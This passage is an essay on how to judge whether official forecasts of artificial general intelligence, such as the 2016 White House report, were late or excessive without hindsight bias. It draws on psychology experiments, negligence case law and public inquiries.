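# Judging whether an official AI forecast was late or excessive without hindsight bias

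## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement of a forecast

Governments and public bodies often forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do and when. These official forecasts appear in strategy papers, ministers' speeches and advisers' evidence to parliaments. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as people across the full range of cognitive tasks, although official texts define the term in different ways. Over the past decade, some governments have moved from calling AGI remote to planning for it. Some critics say officials were late, meaning that their beliefs or actions lagged behind what the evidence of the time required. Others call the newer forecasts excessive because they went further than the evidence supported.

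An official in 2020 might have thought that AGI was decades away. Whether that was a mistake or a fair reading of the evidence depends on what a careful person could have known at the time, but anyone judging it today has also seen the AI models that came later. Psychologists have studied this problem for about fifty years, mostly with wars, operations and floods. They have measured how much knowing a result changes people's judgement of what came before it, and the effect is large enough to matter for any claim that a forecast was late or excessive.

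### Hindsight bias, outcome bias and resulting

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how things turned out, even when the rater has all the information the decision-maker had. Annie Duke, a writer and former poker player, borrowed the term "resulting" from poker for inferring the quality of a decision from its result.

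Outcome bias, hindsight bias and resulting often occur together, but each can occur alone. Suppose an official in 2020 had a written estimate on file that AI had a 5 per cent chance of passing some difficult test by 2025, and that every specialist, then and now, accepts the estimate as sound. The official turned down an expensive programme of preparation because of that estimate, and AI then passed the test in 2024. A reviewer reads the file, agrees that 5 per cent was the right number and that the programme was not worth funding at those odds, and still faults the official's judgement. This is outcome bias alone, because the reviewer's view of the odds has not changed. Insisting that the chance must have looked more like 30 per cent at the time would be hindsight bias, even if the reviewer had no opinion about the programme. A reviewer who never opens the file, and concludes that the official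 must have blundered because AI passed the test, is making the error called resulting.

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, point out that someone who knows only the result may reasonably suspect that a bad decision led to a bad outcome, since the result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew. According to the law review article *Hindsight Evidence*, courts have no consistent way of deciding when a result is evidence about the decision. The result becomes less useful as a reviewer learns more about what the official knew, and once the reviewer can see what the official saw, it adds nothing about the quality of the choice.

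### Beliefs as probabilities

A probability is a figure between 0 and 100 per cent that expresses how strongly a person expects something. A person's probability before seeing a new piece of evidence is called the prior. Updating means changing that figure in response to the evidence, and the size of the change should depend on how much better the evidence fits one possibility than the other.

Baron and Hershey illustrated this with packs of cards. A player who draws a red card from an ordinary pack and puts it back learns nothing about the next draw, because the player already knows that half the cards are red. With a pack of unknown make-up, the player does learn something. Suppose the unknown pack is either three-quarters red or one-quarter red, and the player thinks the two equally likely, so the prior probability that it is mostly red is 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. A red card is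 three times as probable from the mostly red pack, so drawing one raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If the player returns the card, shuffles and draws red again, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. A black card on the first draw would have lowered the probability to 25 per cent.

The player who said 50 per cent at the start was right to say it, even if the chance later rose to 90. An official who gave AGI a small chance in 2020 and a larger one a few years later may likewise have been right on both dates. Raising the estimate doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong. A single event can't show that a low probability was mistaken either, because things with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten.

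### How an outcome changes the remembered odds

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 article), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of each of four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that gave one of the endings as the true one. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of the four read a false one.

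Students who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57.2 per cent, compared with 33.8 per cent among students who saw no ending. A false report of a Gurkha victory also raised the Gurkhas' estimated chance, from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using the British-Gurkha conflict, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy, which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who read an ending found it more probable than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading an ending roughly doubled its estimated odds, and the effect was largest for the endings that had seemed least likely.

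Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed relevant to students. On a seven-point scale of relevance, the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 among students given no ending, 4.11 among those who read of a Gurkha victory and 5.78 among those who read of a British one. *Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974), a plain-language report on the same research, describes the case of an Oregon prison warden who was responsible for an overnight pass issued to a convicted murderer. The man had been a model prisoner, but he absconded. A local newspaper then concluded that his record, "as we read it now", showed he could not be trusted. Before the escape, his good behaviour in prison had counted in his favour. Evidence about AI can be reread in the same way. A research result that was one of many in 2020 can look like an unmistakable signal to someone who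 knows what it led to.

The students may have answered the wrong question and reported what they now believed, so Fischhoff asked 80 others to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their figures for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high on average. He then asked 94 more to guess how students who had not known the ending had answered. They were trying to be fair, but their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Their task closely resembles that of a critic who says what officials ought to have expected in 2020.

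A more serious objection is that some of the rise may be legitimate learning. Fischhoff accepts this for events that repeat. A judge who has seen four such campaigns, two of them won by the Gurkhas, may properly raise an estimate of 50 per cent on hearing of another Gurkha victory. He also accepts that nobody can prove the true odds of a single event. If someone claims there was a 7 per cent chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s, the fact that no such war happened rules out only an estimate of 100 per cent. But estimates also rose among students who read a made-up ending, and they had learned nothing true about the war with the Gurkhas. Even when the learning is legitimate, it improves later forecasts but doesn't show what an earlier forecaster should have said.

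Hindsight bias and learning seem to come from the same process. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* reports a 2023 finding by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur that people who learned some true values in a field misremembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, but also made better estimates of new items. If that is right, having learned the most from the past few years of AI does not make someone the most reliable judge of what others knew before those years.

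Attempts to replicate the 1975 result have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures and one success. Seda and colleagues, whose 2025 attempt failed, concluded that the original replicates poorly. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, using the version in which people try to ignore the outcome. They also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people, for which FORRT reports a moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. It would be unwise to assume that Fischhoff's figure of 10.8 points applies unchanged to AI policy. But the evidence for the bias extends well beyond his students. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers that discuss it, with evidence from medicine, auditing, elections and the law.

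### Three levels of the bias

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels, each of which builds on the one below. The lowest is distorted memory ("I said it would happen"), where people misremember their earlier judgement. The second is inevitability ("It had to happen"), the belief that no other result was possible given the circumstances. The highest is foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), the belief that one could have predicted the result oneself.

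People in a dispute about AI may show different levels of hindsight bias. An adviser who recalls warning ministers in 2020, but whose memo from that year was milder, has a distorted memory. A commentator who holds that larger models were always going to produce what they produced is claiming inevitability. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't support the charge against the official, because an event can be inevitable without anyone being able to foresee it. Only foreseeability bears directly on blame, and Roese and Vohs find that it is the level most susceptible to motive. People who had some control over a bad result tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it all along. In a dispute over a late forecast, the official had some control and the critic was a bystander, so a reader should discount both the official's claim that the result was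 unforeseeable and the critic's claim to have foreseen it.

People who accuse an official of issuing a forecast too late may misremember when they themselves became convinced. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) in which people gave repeated estimates while a sequence of events unfolded, then tried to reconstruct those estimates once they knew the outcome. Participants remembered the shape of their growing confidence quite accurately, but placed it too early. The sequence lasted less than a minute, so the experiment can't show how many months off a critic of AI policy is likely to be, but it suggests the direction of the error. Someone who became convinced about AI in 2023 may sincerely remember being convinced in 2021, and then judge the official against that earlier date.

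### Why the bias runs both ways

Hindsight favours whatever happened, or whatever people believe happened, so it does not always favour those who sounded the alarm. In Fischhoff's experiments, people who were told that an ending had occurred judged it more likely, and this held for all four endings, including stalemates. A CIA (1999) chapter on the evaluation of intelligence analysis describes a study that found the same effect with real forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, 119 people estimated the chances of various events, and they later tried to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84 per cent of them remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had occurred. They also remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not occurred, though this error was smaller.

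A year of rapid progress makes the cautious official of 2020 look blind, and a year of disappointing models makes an alarmed official look foolish, even though the evidence each had at the time is unchanged. An official who planned for AGI because it had a one-in-five chance of arriving may have been right about that chance even if AGI didn't arrive. People disagree about what counts as AGI, so the outcome of a forecast is often disputed, but this gives reviewers only limited protection from hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students shifted their judgements even when the ending they were given was false, and a widespread impression that AGI has nearly arrived, or that progress has stalled, could plausibly affect a reviewer in the same way.

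### Marking the same decision twice

Hindsight bias distorts people's judgement of how likely an outcome was. Baron and Hershey tested whether outcomes also affect how people judge a decision when the probabilities are fixed and known. They asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and rated the same decision −0.05 when the man died.

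Across all the matched pairs, the students rated the successful case higher 44 per cent of the time, the failure higher 9 per cent of the time, and the two equally the rest of the time. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight were confident that they had ignored the result, but all four showed the bias in their ratings.

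The students may have suspected the physician of knowing something extra, so Baron and Hershey also tested bets on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing extra to know. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result of the option he rejected also affected the ratings. If he took the $200, his choice scored 9.3 when the gamble would have paid off and 15.1 when it would have failed. An official who declines to act on a forecast is in much the same position, because later events will show what acting would have led to.

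The medical experiment had a small sample of only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people and a preregistered analysis plan in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Unlike the students, these participants did not see both halves of a pair, and the effect appeared again.

### The flood, and a warning that failed

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied the problem using a decision like one a public authority might face. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about whether the city of Duluth should pay an operator to watch its new drawbridge through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the students were told to hire the operator if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent a year. One group heard the case as a planning hearing,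 before any winter had passed. Of those 25 students, 19 (76 per cent) thought the precaution unnecessary.

A second group heard nearly the same testimony, presented as a trial. The city had not hired an operator, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and a bakery had flooded. The judge told these students to use only what the city could have known when it decided. Even so, 15 of 26 (about 58 per cent) found the city negligent for a choice that three-quarters of the first group would have made. For a third group, the judge also warned that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked the students to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. In that group, 14 of 25 (56 per cent) found the city negligent.

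The groups were small, and Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that their experiment shows only that the groups disagreed, not which was right. People may underrate disasters that have not yet happened, in which case the planners were too relaxed and the jurors partly corrected them. Critics of an AI forecast can likewise argue that officials neglected a danger because it had no precedent. That is a fair argument, but it needs evidence from the time the forecast was made, and the danger's later occurrence does not count as such evidence.

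### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does little by itself. The CIA chapter describes people who were briefed on the bias, including the results of earlier experiments, and told to compensate for it, but could not. Conklin (2022), however, in *I Knew It All Along*, tested a warning that mock jurors heard before any evidence, and according to JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight* it significantly lowered their estimates of how likely an injury had been. Those lower estimates may still have been too high. Early timing may help, but it cannot fully explain the result, because the judge in the flood experiment also gave part of the warning at the start.

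Making people explain how something else could have happened works more reliably. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians saw a patient's symptoms, learned the correct diagnosis and then estimated how likely it had looked. Those who first had to give a reason for each of the competing diagnoses showed less bias, but still some. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their own warning fell short because they invited jurors to imagine other outcomes without requiring them to state any. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to find a tenth take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

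For the official of 2020, that means the reviewer writes down two or three believable ways AI could have disappointed, using only what people knew then. Larger models might have stopped improving, for example, or the money to train them might have run out. A reviewer of an alarmed forecast should instead explain how it could have come true. The CIA chapter offers a quicker check for anyone investigating a supposed failure of foresight, which is to ask whether the opposite outcome would have looked predictable from the same information. If so, the information did not settle which outcome would occur.

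Expertise may not protect against hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that one pooled analysis found less bias among experts, but a later, larger one found no relation between expertise and bias. Experience seems to help where feedback is quick and clear, as it is for weather forecasters, but political experts seldom get such feedback. Professional duty does not remove the bias either. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which judges who knew that harm had followed found it more foreseeable, and found negligence more often, than judges who did not know.

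In 1974, Fischhoff advised reviewers to rely less on their own judgement and more on minutes, memos and diaries written by people who did not yet know the outcome. He also suggested disguising the case and putting it to peers who do not know the outcome either, and he urged forecasters to keep a dated record of their predictions and reasons. If an official wrote in 2020 that "AGI is unlikely before 2040, perhaps one chance in ten, and these results would change my mind", a reviewer can test that forecast. If the official said only that AGI was "decades away", the reviewer has to supply the probability while already knowing what happened next.

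## Stating the charge and choosing the standard

When an official has said only that AGI is "decades away", a reviewer should first write down exactly what the official claimed. The record should include the event, the date by which it would or would not happen, the probability, the person or body speaking, and the kind of statement. A prediction gives the speaker's own view of how likely something is. A planning assumption is an event that officials agree to prepare for, whether or not they expect it. Officials may also report what experts think, with or without agreeing.

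Critics can easily mistake a planning assumption for a prediction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a paper addressed mainly to US policymakers, uses the examples of a crisis over Taiwan and an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Both call for comprehensive planning even if officials think them improbable, so a critic who quotes such a plan has not shown that the government expected the event.

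### The White House forecast of October 2016

In October 2016 the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The Council coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. One of its subcommittees wrote the report after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. The report's forecast of AGI appears twice, in different words.

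In the covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed humans in broadly applicable intelligence in the next 20 years. This is a prediction with named speakers, an end date of 2036 and a rough probability. On page 7, the Council described a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", and added that its Committee on Technology agreed. This second prediction has no end date or probability. Because the committee adopted the experts' view, a critic can fairly hold the committee to it. But the committee might have described that view correctly and still have been wrong to agree with it.

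Anyone stating the charge also needs to define the event carefully. The Council's definition required behaviour "at least as advanced as a person" across all cognitive tasks, so a machine that matched people at most jobs but failed at a few cognitive tasks would not count.

The committee described the experts fairly well, though "consensus" was too strong a word. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a collection by a non-profit institute that studies risks from advanced AI, includes what two professional societies told the White House that summer. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery wrote that most experts thought it "decades away and might never be realized". According to AI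 Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni put one question to 193 AAAI fellows, and 67 per cent of those who replied expected superintelligence in more than 25 years. Another 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, and none expected it within ten. Brown, reporting the same survey for the news site Inverse, put the number of replies at about 80.

All of these answers concern superintelligence, and an expert could expect AGI well before that. The Council also knew that some experts disagreed. A footnote to its sentence about the consensus gave expert dates for AGI ranging from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries away.

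### From "very unlikely" to a percentage

A reader could turn the page 7 forecast into a chance of about 5 per cent that general AI arrives by 2036, but the reader would have to supply both the date and the chance of error, because the committee gave neither. The committee wrote flatly that general AI would not arrive for "decades". The plural means at least two decades, which leads to 2036. Sensible people allow for some chance of being wrong even when they make flat statements about the future. If the reader sets that chance at one in twenty, the result is 5 per cent.

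The covering letter's wording is easier to convert into a number, because US intelligence agencies have an official scale for phrases such as "very unlikely". *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 per cent and "almost no chance" as 1 to 5 per cent. The directive binds intelligence agencies and not the White House science office, so Holdren and Smith may have meant something else. But the CIA, the National Security Agency and ODNI all had seats on the subcommittee that wrote the report.

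Ten weeks later, the Executive Office of the President's follow-up report on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), repeated the sentence but called human-level AI in the next 20 years "unlikely" instead of "very unlikely". Holdren and Smith signed the covering letter with three colleagues. On the intelligence scale, dropping "very" moves the forecast from 5–20 per cent to 20–45 per cent. The signatories gave no reason for the change, which may be only an editor's cut. ODNI requires intelligence analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones, and such an explanation would have shown whether the forecast had really changed.

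Readers have long disagreed about what words of probability mean. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent discusses a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but he found that colleagues who had approved the wording had in mind anything from 20 to 80 per cent. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, later surveyed intelligence readers and found that they generally agreed about "probable" and a few equivalents but often disagreed about other terms.

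"Decades" is just as vague. In an interview that MIRI quotes, President Obama spoke of seeing general AI coming over "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are". If the committee meant at least three decades, the 5 per cent is the chance of AGI by 2046. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of no AGI in the first 20 of those 30 years is 0.95 raised to the power of two-thirds, or about 0.966, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is roughly 3 per cent.

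The Council's report also cites a survey that implies a much higher figure. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. A straight line between those points gives about 41 per cent by 2036. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, the median years for the same two probabilities were 2024 and 2050, which gives about 28 per cent.

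| Reading | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| "At least decades" as 30 years, with a 5% chance of error | about 3% |
| "At least decades" as 20 years, with a 5% chance of error | 5% |
| "Very unlikely" (October letter), on the scale of ODNI | 5–20% |
| "Unlikely" (December letter), on the same scale | 20–45% |
| Most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom, straight line | about 28% |
| All respondents in Müller and Bostrom, straight line | about 41% |

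The survey rows show why Etzioni's result can't settle the probability. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell's reply to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review, points out that the earlier survey would have predicted his result. An expert who thinks there is an even chance by 2050 will tick "more than 25 years" while still giving a real chance to earlier dates. The rows do not show what the officials believed. The Council called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain", and doing most professions is an easier target than matching people across every cognitive task.

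Another survey from the same year can't be used as evidence against the White House, because its results came out in May 2017, seven months after the October report. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. It is useful here as a warning about wording. Researchers asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a 10 per cent chance within 9 years. Others were asked the logically similar question of when every occupation would be fully automatable, and they gave a 10 per cent chance only within 20 years.

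The charge can reverse depending on what probability the reviewer reads into the forecast. Suppose a careful review finds that the evidence of 2016 supported a 15 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. If the White House forecast meant 5 per cent, it was too low by a factor of three, and therefore late. If it meant 20 per cent, it was slightly too high, and at 30 per cent it was excessive. The reviewer should therefore fix the reading before weighing the evidence, and drop any charge that holds only under the least generous reading. For the October report, 5 to 20 per cent is the fairest range, because Holdren and Smith gave a date and a recognisable term of probability. Nobody can yet score the forecast by its result, since ten of the 20 years remain.

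Critics have to be as precise as officials. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, made his charge six weeks after the October report, so later AI models can't have influenced him. He objected that the White House had compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing, when he thought the right comparison was the evolution of the human brain. He wrote that AI would "eventually" do every job better and more cheaply than people. But he gave no date or probability, so someone could accept everything he wrote about AI's eventual effects and still think AGI very unlikely by 2036.

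### Late or excessive, in belief or in action

"Late" and "excessive" can each describe what a government believed or what it did, so there are four possible charges. Given the evidence officials had, a belief is late if they gave AGI too low a probability or too distant a date, and excessive if they gave it too high a probability or too early a date. An action is late if a government took a justified measure too slowly or not at all, and excessive if it went further than a sound belief would warrant.

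A government can judge the evidence fairly and still act too late or do too much. Suppose that in 2022 a government put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 15 per cent, and that specialists with differing views agree it weighed the evidence fairly. Its ministers decided that this chance justified a small unit to test new AI models, but took three years to hire anyone. The forecast was sound and the measure proportionate, but the government acted late. If it had set up the unit promptly and also told every school to stop teaching programming, its forecast would still have been sound, but its response would have been excessive.

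A government can also hold a mistaken belief and still act well. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, note that a government may be completely surprised by an event yet well prepared for it, because soldiers and emergency services can deal with many kinds of crisis. A government would be in that position if it had dismissed AGI but had built a strong unit to test the AI used in its hospitals.

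In the 2016 report, the committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not those fears were justified. It proposed dealing with existing risks to security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term capabilities. If that argument is right, a forecast that was too low did little harm to policy. To show that the government acted too late, and not only that it believed the forecast too late, a critic has to name a measure that a better forecast would have required and that the government failed to take.

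It is hard to identify a measure that a sounder forecast would have prompted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20 per cent forecast about whether any particular course of action would change the odds. The Council had also recommended three kinds of monitoring: its own subcommittee should track milestones in AI and report to senior officials, the government should watch progress abroad, and companies should tell the government when milestones were near. One measure it may have missed is research funding. The submission from Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford named four research topics that were ready for funding, including how to stop an AI system from resisting interruption. The critic would have to show that a government with a sounder forecast would have paid for that work, and that this government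 did not.

### What to expect of analysts and ministers

Once the charge is clear, the reviewer needs a standard of competent performance. Ikani and colleagues devised one for judging whether European governments should have been surprised by events such as the Arab uprisings and Russia's seizure of Crimea. They drew on more than 170 interviews over 11 years. Their framework covers threats that build slowly as well as sudden attacks, so it is a reasonable fit for AI.

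They begin by asking how surprised officials were, before asking whether anyone was at fault. If a government thought an event impossible or very unlikely, it has to revise its beliefs heavily when the event occurs, and they call this a significant surprise. If it thought the event possible but unlikely, the surprise is only partial. AGI before 2036 would therefore be a significant surprise given the views in the October letter and a partial one given those in the December letter, although two people helped write both.

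Analysts have to meet three criteria, starting with accuracy. Ikani and colleagues treat a wrong answer as a reason to investigate further. Following the political scientist Robert Jervis, they separate errors that occur despite a sound process from errors that better collection or analysis would have avoided. A low estimate for AGI counts against officials only if they failed to take a step they could have taken, such as asking researchers for probabilities as well as dates.

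Timeliness conflicts with accuracy because an analyst who waits for more evidence will be surer but may leave ministers too little time to use the advice. For example, a government that wants people who can test advanced AI must recruit and train them before it needs them, so a confident warning in the year AGI arrives is of little use.

The remaining criterion for analysts is convincingness, which means putting a judgement in words that a busy reader will understand and believe, without overstating the analyst's certainty. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers took a "fair chance" of success to mean that success was likely, although it meant a chance of about one in three. "For at least decades" is similarly vague, because a minister who reads it can't tell whether the chance by 2036 is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

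Three separate criteria apply to ministers and other decision-makers. They should give a well-supported warning due attention, although Ikani and colleagues partly excuse them for putting urgent and certain problems ahead of distant ones. Blame depends on how the warning arrived, so a minister who ignored a personal briefing on AGI, backed by officials from several departments, deserves more blame than one who missed a paragraph in an annex.

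Decision-makers should also be open to claims that contradict what they already think. Jervis found that once US agencies had concluded that Iraq was producing weapons of mass destruction, each person who held that view grew more confident because everyone else held it too. The White House did better in 2016, at least in procedure. Before finishing its report, it asked the public for comments and published them, including some from people who took AGI seriously.

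Finally, decision-makers should accept sound analysis as a description of the likely future, even if they then decide not to act on it. They may reject a claim from a source with a known bias. For example, an official may reasonably discount an AI company's prediction of imminent AGI because the company gains from the excitement. But that bias does not excuse the official from reading the company's published results. Ikani and colleagues would hold decision-makers to account for disbelief that comes from laziness, unwillingness to admit an earlier mistake or wishful thinking.

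Three groups of circumstances raise or lower these expectations. One is the difficulty of the case. Forecasting is harder when information is secret, events move fast, the future breaks sharply from past trends or sources have lost credibility. Western governments were slow to believe Georgia's account of Russian intentions in 2008 because Georgia had a reputation for raising false alarms. AI researchers had a similar reputation. The National Science and Technology Council recalled that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat humans at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. It also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away.

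The others are the government's existing capabilities and its political circumstances. After the crisis in Ukraine, several European countries regretted having let their number of Russia specialists fall since the Cold War. A government without machine learning staff is in a similar position, although this excuse weakens each year it fails to hire any. Elections and emergencies also take up ministers' time. The October 2016 report came out less than four weeks before a presidential election, which left the administration little time to act on it.

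Ikani and colleagues built their framework for governments that failed to foresee something, so a reviewer testing a charge of excess has to reverse it and ask whether analysts overstated their confidence, and whether ministers were open to evidence that AI was progressing more slowly than they thought. The overestimate of Iraq's weapons is the obvious precedent. The framework also doesn't set a standard for how well analysts and ministers should have performed, a question courts have had to decide for other professionals in negligence cases.

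### What the law expects of a careful professional

Judges have been deciding what people should have foreseen for more than 150 years, although a court is unlikely to try an official for a poor AI forecast. The basic test in negligence is what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. In *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), an exceptionally hard frost made a water company's plug leak, and the water flooded a house. The court found that the company had guarded against the frosts a reasonable person would expect and did not have to guard against one so extreme.

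The test depends only on what people knew beforehand. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men were paralysed after spinal injections in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. Nobody in the hospital knew this could happen, though doctors did by the time of the trial. Lord Justice Denning rejected the claim, saying the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles".

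English law compares professionals with their peers because an ordinary reasonable person is a poor standard for specialist work. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient given no relaxant drug broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy. Some doctors would have used the drug, while others thought it too risky. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if another body disagrees, and the jury found for the hospital.

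The House of Lords set a limit on this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), where a two-year-old boy had suffered a cardiac arrest in hospital. The experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway beforehand. The Lords held that a court need not accept an expert opinion just because respected people hold it. The opinion must have a logical basis, and the experts must have weighed the risks and benefits. Judges would seldom find that a body of professional opinion failed this test, and they did not find so in Bolitho's case.

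The White House forecast of 2016 passes the *Bolam* test comfortably. The largest professional societies in the field had told the government much the same, and most of the fellows in Etzioni's survey had put superintelligence more than 25 years away. *Bolitho* is harder to apply because it requires examining the committee's reasons. These included the long record of over-optimistic predictions and the fact that attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had "made little headway over many decades". Both are fair grounds for doubting that AGI was near.

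But the record of failed predictions also shows that experts are bad at dating AGI, so it is a reason to be less confident about any date, including a distant one. The Council itself cited a review of technology forecasts that found those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. It also cited the survey with a median of 50 per cent by 2040, but never explained how that fitted with "very unlikely" by 2036. It could have pointed out that 72 of the survey's 170 responses came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, and that the most-cited authors gave a later date. A forecast of 5 to 20 per cent therefore passes the *Bolitho* test, though the Council left out part of the reasoning that would support it. The flat statement that AGI would not come for at least decades is harder to defend, because the Council's own evidence did not justify that much confidence.

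### How public inquiries have handled hindsight

Hindsight bias is hardest to avoid in official inquiries, because they begin after a disaster, when the public wants to know who was to blame. The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, wrote that it had asked whether insights that seemed obvious later "would really have been meaningful at the time". It still found fault, including a failure of imagination. Part of its case was that the US government had spent decades after Pearl Harbor developing methods for detecting a surprise attack, such as imagining how an enemy might carry one out and listing the signs to look for. It concluded that officials had not really tried these methods against the threat of hijacked aircraft. A reviewer can make that criticism without assuming that anyone should have predicted the attack.

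Britain's Iraq Inquiry, under Sir John Chilcot, reported in July 2016 on the 2003 invasion. Tony Blair, the former prime minister, told the inquiry nobody could have known in advance about the difficulties that followed. Chilcot replied, "We do not agree that hindsight is required." He said the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity in Iraq "were each explicitly identified before the invasion".

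This is the best kind of answer to a plea of hindsight, because it relies on documents written before the event. But Chilcot's wording establishes only that someone had identified the risks. Governments identify many risks, and most never materialise. To show that officials should have acted on one, a critic also needs to know how likely the authors thought it was and who read their work. For example, the footnote in the 2016 White House report proves that officials knew some experts expected AGI as early as 2030, but it doesn't show that officials should have planned for that date, because it also cites experts who thought AGI was centuries away.

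The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its Module 2 report on political decision-making in November 2025. Hallett acknowledged that governments had faced unenviable choices under extreme pressure, but summed up their response as "too little, too late". She tied this criticism to dates, saying that by the end of January 2020 it should have been clear that the virus was a serious and immediate threat, and that February was a lost month. She was harsher about the autumn, calling it inexcusable that governments repeated mistakes they had made in the spring. By then they had their own experience to learn from, so she could expect more of them.

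The report also includes an estimate, from later modelling, that locking down a week earlier, on 16 March, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Ministers could not have known this figure in March 2020, and a reader who starts from it is open to outcome bias. A reviewer of AI policy should therefore judge whether a forecast was late separately from estimating the harm caused by the delay.

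### When a whole profession is wrong together

A critic may object that this standard excuses too many people. If officials need only agree with a responsible body of experts, and the experts are all wrong, then nobody is at fault, however bad the result. This objection seems especially strong for AI, because most leading researchers told governments in 2016 that there was little to worry about.

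Courts sometimes hold people liable for a mistake even when most of their profession makes it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable even though most tug owners did not supply radios, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a useful device. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), solicitors in Hong Kong handed over a client's money on another solicitor's promise to send the documents later, and that solicitor ran off with it. Almost every firm in Hong Kong worked this way, but the judges still found negligence because the danger was obvious and the firm could easily have avoided it.

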